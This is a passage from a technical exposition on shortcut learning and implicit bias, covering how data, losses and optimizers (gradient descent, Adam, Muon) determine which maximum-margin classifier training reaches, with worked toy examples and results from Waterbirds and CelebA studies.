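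The theorem assumes that the length grows. Nagarajan and colleagues checked this assumption on MNIST digits, separating 0–4 from 5–9 with 50,000 random features of each image. They then added a shortcut coordinate about a tenth as large as the rest of the input. As the shortcut's agreement with the label in training rose from chance to 100%, the maximum margin classifier's accuracy fell on test images with the shortcut reversed. They found similar results for two classes of CIFAR10. They do not explain why the length grows, but suspect it is because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

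Their experiments with neural networks go beyond what the theorem covers. In one, they drew colored lines on CIFAR10 images, and the color matched the class in half of the training set. The accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image network, fell by at least 10% on test images where that correlation no longer held. In another, they tinted 18,000 pictures of cats and dogs, making about 20 greenish and the rest bluish. The tint was independent of the label, but accuracy was still at least 20% lower on greenish test pictures.

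The paper explains the second result by a hidden shortcut. Subtracting one color channel from the other leaves a copy of the picture, which is positive or negative depending on the tint. A classifier can use this copy to identify the animal in bluish pictures, but the same weights give the opposite answer for greenish ones, so the greenish pictures act as rare counterexamples. The failure diminished when 10% of the training pictures were greenish. This explanation fits the results, but a neural network has no margin in the linear sense, so the paper measures how far the weights move from their starting point instead of their length. That distance also grew with the number of examples when the step size was fixed, but it levelled off in a run where the step size decreased.

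Geometric skew concerns the limit of training. The paper also describes statistical skew, which can make a model rely on a shortcut if training stops before that limit. A later section covers statistical skew.

### Larger models and the cost of memorization

In the toy example, a larger N makes it easier to memorize a counterexample. A larger model can also make memorizing easier, because it has more ways to tell individual examples apart. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested whether larger models rely more on shortcuts. They used two image datasets that later became standard tests. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background, which is either water or land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from non-blond celebrities, and the shortcut is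 gender, because few of the blond people are men. Label and shortcut together divide each dataset into four groups, and the worst-group error is the highest error rate among them.

The models were trained with reweighting, which weights each example's loss so that all groups count equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training example exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, a linear classifier had its lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, with 90 random features. Versions large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. Average error fell as the models grew on both datasets. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size.

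The theory of separable data explains this pattern. Giving an example more weight in the loss has the same effect as copying it, so it changes the classifier that training converges to only when the model is too small to fit all the data. Reweighting can therefore help a small model but lose its effect on a large one trained to convergence.

Sagawa and colleagues also prove that the maximum margin classifier can rely on the shortcut in a linear model with explicit memorization features. Under the theorem's conditions, the intended feature has the wrong sign in at least 16% of examples, while the shortcut feature is nearly noise-free. A classifier that uses only the intended feature must memorize a fixed fraction of the n training examples, so its squared length grows in proportion to n. A classifier that uses the shortcut needs to memorize only the counterexamples, so its squared length grows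 with their number. If counterexamples are rare enough, the shortcut gives the shorter fitting solution and thus the larger margin.

The theorem requires at least 100 counterexamples that make up at most one in 2,001 training examples, so the training set must have at least 200,000 examples. With enough memorization features, the worst-group error is then at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. Without these features, reweighted training can keep that error below 1/4. The mechanism differs from the one in the toy example, where the intended feature has no noise and the classifier relies on the shortcut because of its scale.

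Assuming that the intended feature is noisy also makes it less clear that using the shortcut is a mistake, because the shortcut then adds information about the label for as long as the correlation lasts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on test data from the training distribution.

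Sagawa and colleagues ran simulations with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority. Their models' worst-group error was 28.5% at the best size and about 55% at very large sizes. When half the examples were counterexamples, the largest models did better than all the small ones, so size was harmful only with certain data. Size also mattered less when the shortcut was noisier relative to the intended feature.

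Later work does not support a general rule that larger models rely more on shortcuts. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained several families of image networks and the language model BERT in the ordinary way, without reweighting. Larger models did no worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. This is compatible with the 2020 result, where ordinary training gave poor worst-group error at every size. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that scaling up pretrained models generally improves worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes. One possible reason is that pretraining changes the features. In the toy example, a better representation could increase a relative to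 b and N, which, by the formula, would reduce reliance on the shortcut.

### Why discarding majority data can help

Copying the counterexamples leaves the hull unchanged, but removing majority examples can shrink it. To see this effect in the toy example, we have to drop the assumption that majority examples have no memorization features. Suppose there are n majority examples, and each has a memorization feature of its own, also of scale N. The same minimization now gives the shortcut a weight of

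b(1/q − 1/n) / (4b²/N² + 1/q + 1/n).

As n grows, this approaches the earlier result, because averaging over many majority examples shrinks their individual components. When n equals q, the weight is zero. With b = 2, N = 4 and two counterexamples, the classifier misclassifies a new counterexample if there are more than ten majority examples. With 100 majority examples, the shortcut's weight is 0.65. Copying each counterexample 50 times would not change this weight, but discarding 98 of the majority examples would reduce it to zero.

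Sagawa and colleagues tried to remedy this by subsampling, which discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. On CelebA this kept only 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model trained on all the data, and the two models had about the same average error. After subsampling, larger models also had lower worst-group error than smaller ones.

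*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) gives an explanation that does not need memorization features. The maximum margin classifier with an offset lies midway between the convex hulls of the two classes. The most extreme examples determine these hulls, and they tend to lie further out in larger groups. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. For a uniform distribution, which has a fixed upper limit, both maxima are close to that limit.

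In their model, all four groups are round clouds of the same shape. In signed examples, the majority cloud is centered at (a, b) and the counterexample cloud is centered 2b away, at (a, −b). Their condition for failure is that the majority sample extends at least 2b, plus a small allowance for chance, further from its center than the counterexample sample does. The hull of the majority then contains the counterexamples, and training converges to the classifier it would reach without them, with weights proportional to (a, b), as in the first version of the toy example. Subsampling makes the two clouds equally wide, which brings the counterexamples back to the edge of the hull.

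Normally distributed clouds can meet this condition if the majority is large enough relative to the counterexamples. Uniformly distributed clouds cannot, because extra examples barely widen them, so the classifier converges to a solution that uses only the intended feature. The paper calls this a contrast between data with and without "heavy tails", but its results compare bounded distributions with ones like the normal, which are usually considered light-tailed. It does not analyze distributions with much heavier tails, such as the Pareto.

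The failure in this model is also milder than in the toy example. In the paper's normally distributed case, the shortcut's weight is at most about 0.41 times the intended feature's weight. This makes a² greater than b², so the classifier still labels a typical counterexample correctly, and its extra errors come from examples far from the center of the distribution. Tails alone therefore do not explain why a model would get most counterexamples wrong.

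To test whether the argument was relevant to real networks, Chaudhuri and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet, then retrained only its last layer on a balanced subsample. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were nearly as large when they first reduced the network's features to the four directions that held about 99% of the variance, which suggests that subsampling can help without many memorization features. The features also had visible tails, but this alone does not show that the tails caused the improvement.

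Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested the maximum margin account more directly. Retraining the last layer is logistic regression on fixed features, so the theorem for linear models should apply, but the layer had still not converged to the maximum margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.29 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity.

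Group balance was a much better predictor. When Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of counterexamples to majority examples, retraining gave significant gains only if the new data were better balanced than the original training set. But worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the ratio approached one to one, so exact balance is not always best. These experiments confirm that balance matters, but they cast doubt on the idea that it works in practice by changing the solution that training would eventually converge to.

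Balancing the classes can leave the groups unbalanced. LaBonte and colleagues discarded examples from the larger class until the classes were equal, without regard to the shortcut. This helped on CelebA, where the rare blond men are in the smaller class, so none were discarded. It hurt on Waterbirds, where the larger class, landbirds, includes a small group photographed on water, and discarding landbirds removed many of these counterexamples. Drawing the smaller class more often, or giving it more weight in the loss, worked at first on CelebA and CivilComments, but with long training worst-group accuracy collapsed to about the level without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few examples that training repeats most often. It would also be expected if extra copies of an example matter early in training but not in the limit.

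### Removing the benefit of memorization

Subsampling by group requires knowing which examples are counterexamples. If a model can keep relying on a shortcut because it memorizes the counterexamples, one alternative is to look for signs of memorization. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) begin *The Pitfalls of Memorization* with a comparison much like the one between the second and third versions of the toy example. In their simulation, the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and is easier to learn than the intended feature. Without features specific to single examples, the model first learns the shortcut, then shifts to the intended feature to fit the counterexamples. When every example also has its own random features, the model uses these to fit the counterexamples and never shifts to the intended feature.

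They prove a corresponding result for linear models with vanishing weight decay, in the limit of many examples. The classifier uses only the intended feature when there are no example-specific features, but its predictions on new inputs follow the shortcut when there are. The proof requires enough example-specific features that the vectors of these features for different examples are nearly at right angles. The shortcut's scale must also be large compared with the length of one such vector divided by the square root of the number of majority examples. The square root comes from the same averaging as in the toy example.

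Their remedy, memorization-aware training, works in three steps:

1. Two networks each train on a random half of the data and then make predictions for the other half. A network cannot have memorized examples it has never seen, so these held-out predictions tend to follow the shortcut.
2. A calibration step converts the predictions into probabilities for each label, based on how often each predicted label turned out to be correct.
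3. A new model trains on all the data, with the logarithms of these probabilities added to its outputs.

Suppose the held-out probability of a counterexample's correct label is 0.1. In a two-class problem, the added term lowers the output for the correct label relative to the wrong one by ln 9, or about 2.2. The new model has to make up that difference, so the loss puts more pressure on it to fit the example. For a majority example with a probability of 0.9, the added term raises the relative output for the correct label by about 2.2, so relearning the shortcut reduces the loss less.

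This adjustment would have no effect in the limit of training a linear model on separable data. Adding a fixed amount to an example's output multiplies its contribution to the weight updates by a constant, just as copying the example does. The method must therefore work through some other part of the process, possibly early stopping, since Bayat and colleagues end training when worst-group accuracy on a validation set stops improving.

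The gains in their experiments are substantial on some datasets and small on others. The table shows worst-group accuracy when no group labels were available, even for validation:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Memorization-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 68.1% |

An earlier method, which also uses held-out mistakes but turns them into group labels, matched the result on Waterbirds and did better on CivilComments, at 72.2%. Bayat and colleagues checked whether memorization had decreased by estimating how much each Waterbirds training example affected the model's prediction on that same example. After ordinary training, the estimated effects were larger for counterexamples than for majority examples. After memorization-aware training, they were smaller overall and similar across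 groups.

Memorization is sometimes harmless. In a regression task with noisy targets, Bayat and colleagues found that weak example-specific features let the model absorb the noise at each training point and still follow the true curve elsewhere. When these features were ten times stronger, the model relied on them so much that it learned the curve only partially. As with N in the toy example, the outcome depended on the scale of these features relative to the feature the model was supposed to learn.

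Memorization scores can also guide the choice of training data. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, argue that a single difficulty score for each example mostly reflects the shortcut, so that an ordinary bird on an unusual background counts as hard. They instead train one network to learn the shortcut and a second to learn what the first misses. Each example is then scored by the loss it accumulates in each network, which requires no group labels. Ordinary training on a tenth of Waterbirds, chosen with these two scores, raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. Like subsampling, this approach changes only the data. Other proposals change the loss, for instance by rewarding equal margins instead of large ones.

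## How the loss and the optimizer change what the same data select

The maximum margin classifier has the largest possible ratio of its smallest training output to the length of its weights. Length has so far meant Euclidean length, the measure for which gradient descent maximizes this ratio. Other optimizers maximize it for other measures, so they can reach different classifiers from the same data.

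A training set with the single signed example (2, 1) is enough to show this. With the logistic loss, the downhill direction is always a positive multiple of (2, 1). Three optimizers that start at zero use it differently:

- Gradient descent adds a multiple of (2, 1) at every step, so the weights point along (2, 1).
- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient component, so they point along (1, 0).
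- Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each component, so they point along (1, 1).

All three classifiers fit the training data. On the new signed example (1, −1.5), their outputs are 0.5, 1 and −0.5, so only the third misclassifies it.

Each optimizer is a form of steepest descent. Among all steps of a given length, it takes the one that lowers the loss fastest, and the three differ in how they measure length. The table shows the output on (2, 1) divided by the length of the weights:

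| Optimizer | Measure of length | Weights (2, 1) | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | **2.24** | 2 | 2.12 |
| Coordinate descent | sum of absolute weights | 1.67 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Sign descent | largest absolute weight | 2.5 | 2 | **3** |

For the exponential loss, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that steepest descent in any norm (measure of length) approaches the largest margin for that norm. This holds for any separable dataset and any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. If only one direction has that margin, the direction of the weights converges to it. The squared loss has no comparable theorem. In an example with this loss, two training inputs and three weights, steepest descent in a non-Euclidean norm reached different fitting solutions with different step sizes. Even with vanishingly small steps, it did not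 reach the solution closest to the start in that norm.

A data condition derived for one norm can therefore fail for another. In the code classifier from the previous section, suppose the intended feature has scale 1, the shortcut has scale 2, and each counterexample has its own memorization feature of scale 4. Gradient descent needs four counterexamples in the training data before it classifies a new one correctly, while coordinate descent needs only two and then puts all its weight on the intended feature. Sign descent misclassifies new counterexamples no matter how many it trains on, because its maximum margin classifier has weight 1 on every feature. This gives an output of 3 on every signed training example but 1 − 2 = −1 on a new counterexample. The norm here is the largest absolute weight, so memorizing one more counterexample does not increase it.

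### Adam moves from one margin toward another

Adam, the standard optimizer for neural networks, behaves like sign descent at first and like gradient descent later. For each weight, it keeps running averages of the gradient and of the squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, with a small constant ε added to the denominator (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch). While the gradients are much larger than ε, the result is close to +1 or −1. Once they are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant, so each step is proportional to the gradient.

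*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) shows that Adam without ε approaches the largest margin in sign descent's norm. Earlier work had found that with any positive ε, Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum margin classifier. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* reconciles these results by calculating how long each phase of training lasts. If the step size shrinks like 1/√t, Adam's steps start to resemble gradient descent's after a number of steps that grows only like the square of log(1/ε). At that point the classifier still has nearly the largest margin in sign descent's norm, and moving it a fixed part of the way toward the Euclidean solution takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. If the step size shrinks like 1/t, the same move takes a number of steps that is exponential in a power of 1/ε.

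The delay arises because the weight vector already has a length of order log(1/ε) when Adam's steps begin to follow the gradient. Turning a vector of that length requires moving it a comparable distance, and once the steps follow the gradient, the distance moved grows only logarithmically in the sum of the step sizes. In simulations with 64 examples in 128 dimensions and ε = 10⁻¹¹, about 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained when the steps already matched the gradient to within about 6%. For small ε, the theoretical limit therefore poorly describes the classifier that Adam has reached at any realistic stopping time.

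These results assume that every step uses the whole training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean maximum margin classifier, even without ε. On other datasets, it can maximize the margin in a norm that depends on the data. Signum, which takes the sign of a running average of gradients, maximizes the same margin as sign descent at any batch size. AdaGrad, a related optimizer, is even harder to predict. Gunasekar and colleagues show that its scaling factors stay bounded, so the starting point and step size can affect the direction it converges to.

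### Spectral descent and the arrangement of memorization features

Muon, a newer alternative to Adam for large networks, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of pieces, each a nonnegative number times the product of a column vector and a row vector of length 1. The column vectors are at right angles to one another, and so are the row vectors. The numbers are the matrix's singular values. Spectral descent, an idealized version of Muon that uses the whole training set at every step, sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient to 1. For example, a diagonal gradient with entries 2 and 1 becomes one with entries 1 and 1, as in sign descent.

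*Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) shows that spectral descent maximizes the margin when a matrix's length is measured by its largest singular value. Many matrices can have this maximum margin, so the result does not determine which one training reaches. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, find the limit of training with the exponential loss for a linear model with matrix inputs and noisy labels.

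Each input in their model is X = yS + λuvᵀ. Here y is the true label, S is a signal matrix common to all examples, u and v are random vectors of length 1, and λ is a strength. Some of the training labels are flipped. Braun and colleagues call λuvᵀ a "shortcut", but it is unrelated to the label and peculiar to one example, so it is a memorization feature. They compare two arrangements:

- Collapsed features all have the same v. An image analogy is one altered pixel per picture, always in the same column.
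- Dispersed features each have their own random v, as if the altered pixel could be anywhere.

The simulation used 100 training examples, 45% of them with flipped labels. The memorization features had strength 125 in a space of 100,000 by 100,000 dimensions, and the signal was a single piece of strength 1. Spectral descent and gradient descent both fitted all the training labels, including the flipped ones, after one step. With collapsed features, spectral descent classified new inputs almost perfectly, while gradient descent stayed near chance. With dispersed features, gradient descent did much better than spectral descent.

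The first step accounts for the collapsed case. Correct labels outnumber flipped ones by 55 to 45, so the signal has a strength of about 0.1 in the average gradient. The memorization features combine into one component with a strength of about 12.5. Gradient descent keeps these proportions. On a new input, the signal contributes 0.1 to the output and the new memorization feature contributes random noise of about 5. Spectral descent sets both strengths to 1, which changes the signal's contribution to 1 and the noise to about 0.4.

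Dispersed features instead form about 100 separate pieces, and a new input matches none of them well. The noise in gradient descent's output is only about 0.016, while the signal is still 0.1. A single step of spectral descent does better, with a signal of 1 and noise of about 0.013, but further training removes nearly all of this signal. The signal raises the outputs on correctly labeled examples and lowers them on flipped ones, so the flipped examples gain influence on the gradient until the two groups balance and the signal cancels. Spectral descent keeps strengthening every memorization piece by nearly the same amount, whereas gradient descent strengthens the pieces of more influential examples faster. A slight difference in influence is therefore enough for gradient descent to fit the flipped labels, and the surplus of correct labels still supports the signal.

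Applied to these settings, the formulas for the model give roughly the following errors on new inputs:

| Memorization features | Gradient descent, limit | Spectral descent, one step | Spectral descent, limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 49% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Dispersed | near 0% | near 0% | 40% |

If the dispersed features were exactly at right angles, spectral descent's limit would contain no signal and its error would be 50%. Random features have tiny correlations, which leave a signal proportional to 1/D, where D is the number of dimensions. The noise is also proportional to 1/D, so the error hardly depends on D. The error falls exponentially with the number of examples, but with 45% of the labels flipped, 100 examples are too few for a low error.

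For a signal of strength 1, the reversal occurs only when λ² is well above the number of examples and well below D. In the simulation, λ² is 15,625, with 100 examples and D = 100,000. Above this range of λ², the theory again favors spectral descent for dispersed features, where its formulas apply. Stopping early is a simple remedy in this model, but Braun and colleagues leave nonlinear models and practical versions of Muon to future work. Predicting the selected solution from the data requires knowing how the memorization features are arranged as well as their number and strength, and the effect of the arrangement depends on the optimizer.

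### Offsets vanish in the limit, but factors do not

A change to the loss can also move the limit, provided that its effect does not fade as the outputs grow. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine three adjustments in what they call the vector-scaling loss:

ω log(1 + e^(ι − Δw·z)).

The weight ω, the offset ι and the factor Δ can differ between classes or groups. Logit adjustment, a common method, sets Δ = 1 and gives rare classes a larger offset.

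For large outputs, an example's coefficient in the gradient is about ωΔe^ι × e^(−Δw·z). Changing ω or ι multiplies this by a constant, just as copying the example does, so it doesn't change the limit on separable data. Changing Δ can change the limit because Δ multiplies the output in the exponent, as replacing z with Δz would. The limiting classifier is the shortest w with Δw·z ≥ 1 for every signed example, known as the cost-sensitive support vector machine. Examples in a group with a smaller Δ therefore need a larger output, at least 1/Δ.

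For the signed examples (2, 0) and (1, 2), the ordinary maximum margin classifier gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second. Setting Δ = 1/2 for the second example makes it act like (0.5, 1), which changes the direction to (2, 3). The outputs on the original examples are then in the ratio 4 to 8. No choice of offsets could produce this direction in the limit.

In the code classifier with b = 2 and N = 4, one counterexample is normally too few for the classifier to get new counterexamples right, but one is enough if its factor Δ is 1/4. In general, the condition for failure becomes 4q/(ΔN²) + 1/b² < 1, so in this formula a counterexample with Δ = 1/4 counts as much as four without the factor. But if Δ is below 1/9, the shortcut's weight turns negative, and the model uses the shortcut in reverse.

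Kini and colleagues prove that the weights that minimize the loss at a given length converge in direction as that length grows, and their gradient descent runs approached the same direction. On Waterbirds, using fixed image features, the cost-sensitive classifier had a lower worst-group error than the standard one when the model was large enough to fit all the training data. When the data are not separable, outputs stay finite and offsets keep their effect. In one of their simulations of this case, with imbalanced classes, logit adjustment did better than the factors they had chosen.

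*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022) compares the two adjustments on normally distributed data with an exponential form of the loss. The analysis allows the shortcut to be as strong as the intended feature, but requires the number of dimensions to exceed n² log n by a constant factor. In some cases, no choice of weights and offsets brings the worst-group error below a fixed level, even as the dimension grows. The error tends to zero if each group's factor is proportional to its share of the data and the weights and offsets are set to match. In this regime, all examples are support vectors, and the classifier outputs exactly 1/Δ on each signed example. Like subsampling by group, the method requires group labels for the training set.

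### Equal margins and a perfect intended feature

One might expect shortcuts to lose their appeal when the intended feature determines the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, prove that the maximum margin classifier can still favor the shortcut. Their inputs have three parts: a shortcut coordinate of scale B, an intended coordinate exactly equal to the label, and random normal coordinates that let a model memorize examples. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of counterexamples and d the number of dimensions. The theorem requires that

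- n is large and k is less than n/10
- d is at least a constant times k log(3n)
- B is above a bound that grows with d and shrinks with k.

With probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the shortcut then contributes more to the output than the intended feature, and accuracy on new counterexamples is at most 50%. The proof constructs weights by summing the signed random coordinates of the counterexamples and scaling the result. These weights raise the output on each counterexample in proportion to d, but change the output on other examples by random amounts that grow only like √d. The classifier can therefore memorize the counterexamples while still fitting the majority.

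Geometric skew, described in the previous section, also occurs with perfect intended features, but Puli and colleagues show that the problem does not require more weights than examples. In a simulation, they trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples that included a shortcut of scale 10, which agreed with the label 90% of the time. The model fitted every training example, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed only 10% of the time, and still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training set.

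Their alternative is to aim for equal margins. The weights that use only the intended coordinate give the same output on every signed example. If there are more examples than dimensions, random data almost surely allow no other weights to do so, because the equations outnumber the unknowns. Puli and colleagues propose four losses that fall as the output m on a signed example rises to some target, then rise again:

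- The damped loss replaces m in the logistic loss with m(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and T is a constant. It is smallest when m is about 1.28T.
- The stitched loss is the logistic loss up to a threshold and its mirror image beyond it.
- The third loss adds the penalty λ log(1 + m²) to the logistic loss.
- The fourth adds λm² instead, a penalty known from earlier work as spectral decoupling.

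The damped loss gave nearly perfect test accuracy in the simulation. On several image and language datasets, these losses matched or beat methods that train one model to find likely counterexamples and then train a second model. They did better than those methods when even the validation data had no shortcut labels.

The theorem on equal margins does not explain such gains in models that can memorize every example. In the code classifier with one counterexample, the maximum margin classifier already has equal margins, yet it relies on the shortcut. Margins are equal whenever every example is a support vector, so a linear model that starts at zero then reaches the same direction whether the loss rewards large margins or equal ones. Vector scaling can help in this case because it makes the required outputs unequal.

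### Shortcuts without margin maximization

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) argues that controlling margins does not necessarily remove the preference for shortcuts. The analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how strongly a small training step on one changes the model's output on the other. For a linear model, it is the inner product of the inputs. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs over the data that the kernel only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. With the squared loss, training reduces the error faster along eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues.

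Lim and colleagues model the data as clusters, with the shortcut present in the largest ones. Let V be the average variance within clusters. The eigenvalue for a direction is V plus the size-weighted average of the cluster centers' squared components in that direction. Directions toward large clusters therefore have large eigenvalues, so the model learns them first, and they keep more influence after training. If the centers are at right angles and one unit from the origin, the output at the center of a cluster with share π of the data has size π/(V + π). With V = 0.1, this is 0.82 for a cluster with 45% of the data and 0.33 for one with 5%. With V = 0.001, both are at least 0.98, so the imbalance depends on the variance within clusters as well as on their sizes.

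A strong penalty on the squared output keeps outputs near zero, where the logistic loss is close to a straight line with slope −1/2. Adding the penalty (λ/2)m² to that line gives, up to a constant, the squared loss with targets ±1/(2λ). The decision boundary therefore approaches the one that the squared loss produces, which already favors the large clusters, so the penalty does not remove that preference. In a two-dimensional test with a small ReLU network, the two boundaries nearly coincided at λ = 1.

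This is consistent with the theorem of Puli and colleagues. Their intended feature has no scatter, so equal margins are attainable, while the clusters of Lim and colleagues overlap slightly and no linear model can give every example the same output. The result for penalties also concerns the limit of very large λ, so it does not show that a moderate, well-tuned penalty fails. It does show that a model can prefer shortcuts without maximizing margins.

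Lim and colleagues also measured how closely different labelings align with the top eigenfunctions of a pretrained ResNet-18. On Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on the shortcut were better aligned than the true labels. But they chose the shortcut labels by hand after inspecting the network's test predictions, so the test does not show that the kernel could be used to identify the shortcut in advance. They also point out that moving a cluster's center further from the origin raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight on that direction, so eigenvalues can be a misleading guide to the trained model.

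## Data conditions that fix the outcome in two-layer neural networks

A linear model has one weight vector, which all the examples act on, but a two-layer ReLU network has a weight vector w for each hidden unit, or neuron. For an input x, each neuron adds v × relu(w·x) to the output, where v is the neuron's outgoing weight and relu replaces negative numbers with 0. An example changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on it, meaning that w·x is positive. The outcome can therefore depend on which neurons are active on which examples at the start of training. For a few kinds of dataset, researchers can still calculate which solution training reaches.

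### A margin theorem for networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theorem for linear models to a large class of networks, called homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. Doubling every weight in a two-layer ReLU network without offsets quadruples the output, so L = 2. Deeper ReLU networks are also homogeneous if they have no offsets after the first layer and no skip connections, which are paths that bypass a layer.

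Scaling the weights of such a network does not change its classifications. Lyu and Li therefore study the normalized margin, which is the smallest training output (multiplied by its label) divided by the length of the full list of weights θ to the power L. They assume a loss with an exponential tail and infinitesimally small steps, an idealization called gradient flow. They also assume that training at some point reaches a loss low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. For the logistic loss summed over the examples, anything below ln 2 is enough, because a misclassified example alone contributes at least that much. From then on:

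- The loss tends to zero and the weights grow without bound. For L = 2, the loss falls like 1/(t log t) and the length of θ grows like the square root of log t.
- A smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, and the gap between the two versions vanishes.
- The direction of θ approaches that of a point satisfying the first-order conditions for minimizing the length of θ while keeping every output, multiplied by its label, at least 1.

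Lyu and Li proved the last statement only for limit points of the direction θ/‖θ‖. Ji and Telgarsky later proved that this direction converges.

The first-order (KKT) conditions require θ to be a combination of the gradients of the training outputs, with nonnegative coefficients that can be positive only for examples whose output is exactly 1. For a linear model, the gradient for a signed example z is z itself, so this reduces to the condition θ = Σαz that identified the maximum margin classifier. In a network, the gradients depend on the weights. For smooth networks, Lyu and Li show that the limit is the maximum margin classifier for the features given by the network's own gradients at that limit. A convex hull still determines the classifier, but this hull cannot be computed from the data before training.

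The margin also grows slowly. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST digits, the normalized margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes with a constant step size, and about 0.0012 when they increased the step size as the loss fell. The normalized margin also rose in a network with offsets, a case the theorem does not cover.

### A limit that is not even a local optimum

The first-order conditions guarantee the largest margin for linear models but not for networks. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives a counterexample with two neurons and two training examples. The inputs are (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labeled +1. Suppose the first neuron starts out active on both inputs, with a positive outgoing weight, and the second is active on neither. The second neuron has zero gradient and never changes, so the first has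 to fit both examples alone and ends up pointing along (0, 1), at a wide angle to both inputs.

Scaled so that both outputs are 1, the first neuron has w = (0, 2) and v = 2. A network with one neuron for each example does the same job with much smaller weights:

| Network | Squared length of all weights | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of training | 8 | 0.125 |
| One neuron per example | 3.88 | 0.258 |

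The limit is not a local optimum, because slightly adjusting both neurons gives a shorter solution. The problem persists when the inputs move a little, and the gap grows without bound as the angle between them approaches 180 degrees. With inputs (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the squared length is about 50 times the minimum.

Vardi and colleagues point out that standard random initialization produces such a start with a constant probability. In this example, if the neurons' directions are uniformly random, that probability is about 0.6%, counting both orders of the neurons, and it is lower in wider networks. But Vardi and colleagues also construct a four-neuron example in which every neuron keeps nonzero weights and the limit is still not a local optimum.

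One positive result for two-layer ReLU networks requires every neuron's input to be nonzero on every training example at the limit. The limit is then a local optimum, though possibly not a global one. This condition depends on the trained network, so one cannot check it from the data before training.

Lyu and Li's assumption that training fits the data can also fail. *When Will Gradient Methods Converge to Max-margin Classifier under ReLU Models?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) studies a single ReLU unit on linearly separable data. Depending on the data and the starting weights, gradient descent may approach the maximum margin direction of all the positive examples or of only some of them. It may also stop with the unit inactive on every example, or oscillate forever.

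### Orthogonally separable data

The outcome is much more predictable if any two inputs with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have a negative one. Phuong and Lampert introduced this condition, called orthogonal separability, in 2021. Under it, any training input multiplied by its label of ±1 can serve as a weight vector that classifies the whole training set correctly. The two inputs in the counterexample violate the condition because they have the same label but an inner product of −15/16.

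For such data, gradient flow from small starting weights leads to a network with two kinds of neuron. Let p₊ be the shortest vector in the convex hull of the positive inputs, and p₋ the shortest vector in the hull of the negative ones. Up to scale, the formulas in Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, give

f(x) = relu(p₊·x / |p₊|²) − relu(p₋·x / |p₋|²).

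Each class thus has its own maximum margin problem, which does not depend on the other class. The classes can be treated separately because p₊ is an average of positive inputs and so has a negative inner product with every negative input. The first term is therefore zero on every negative input, and the second term is similarly zero on every positive input.

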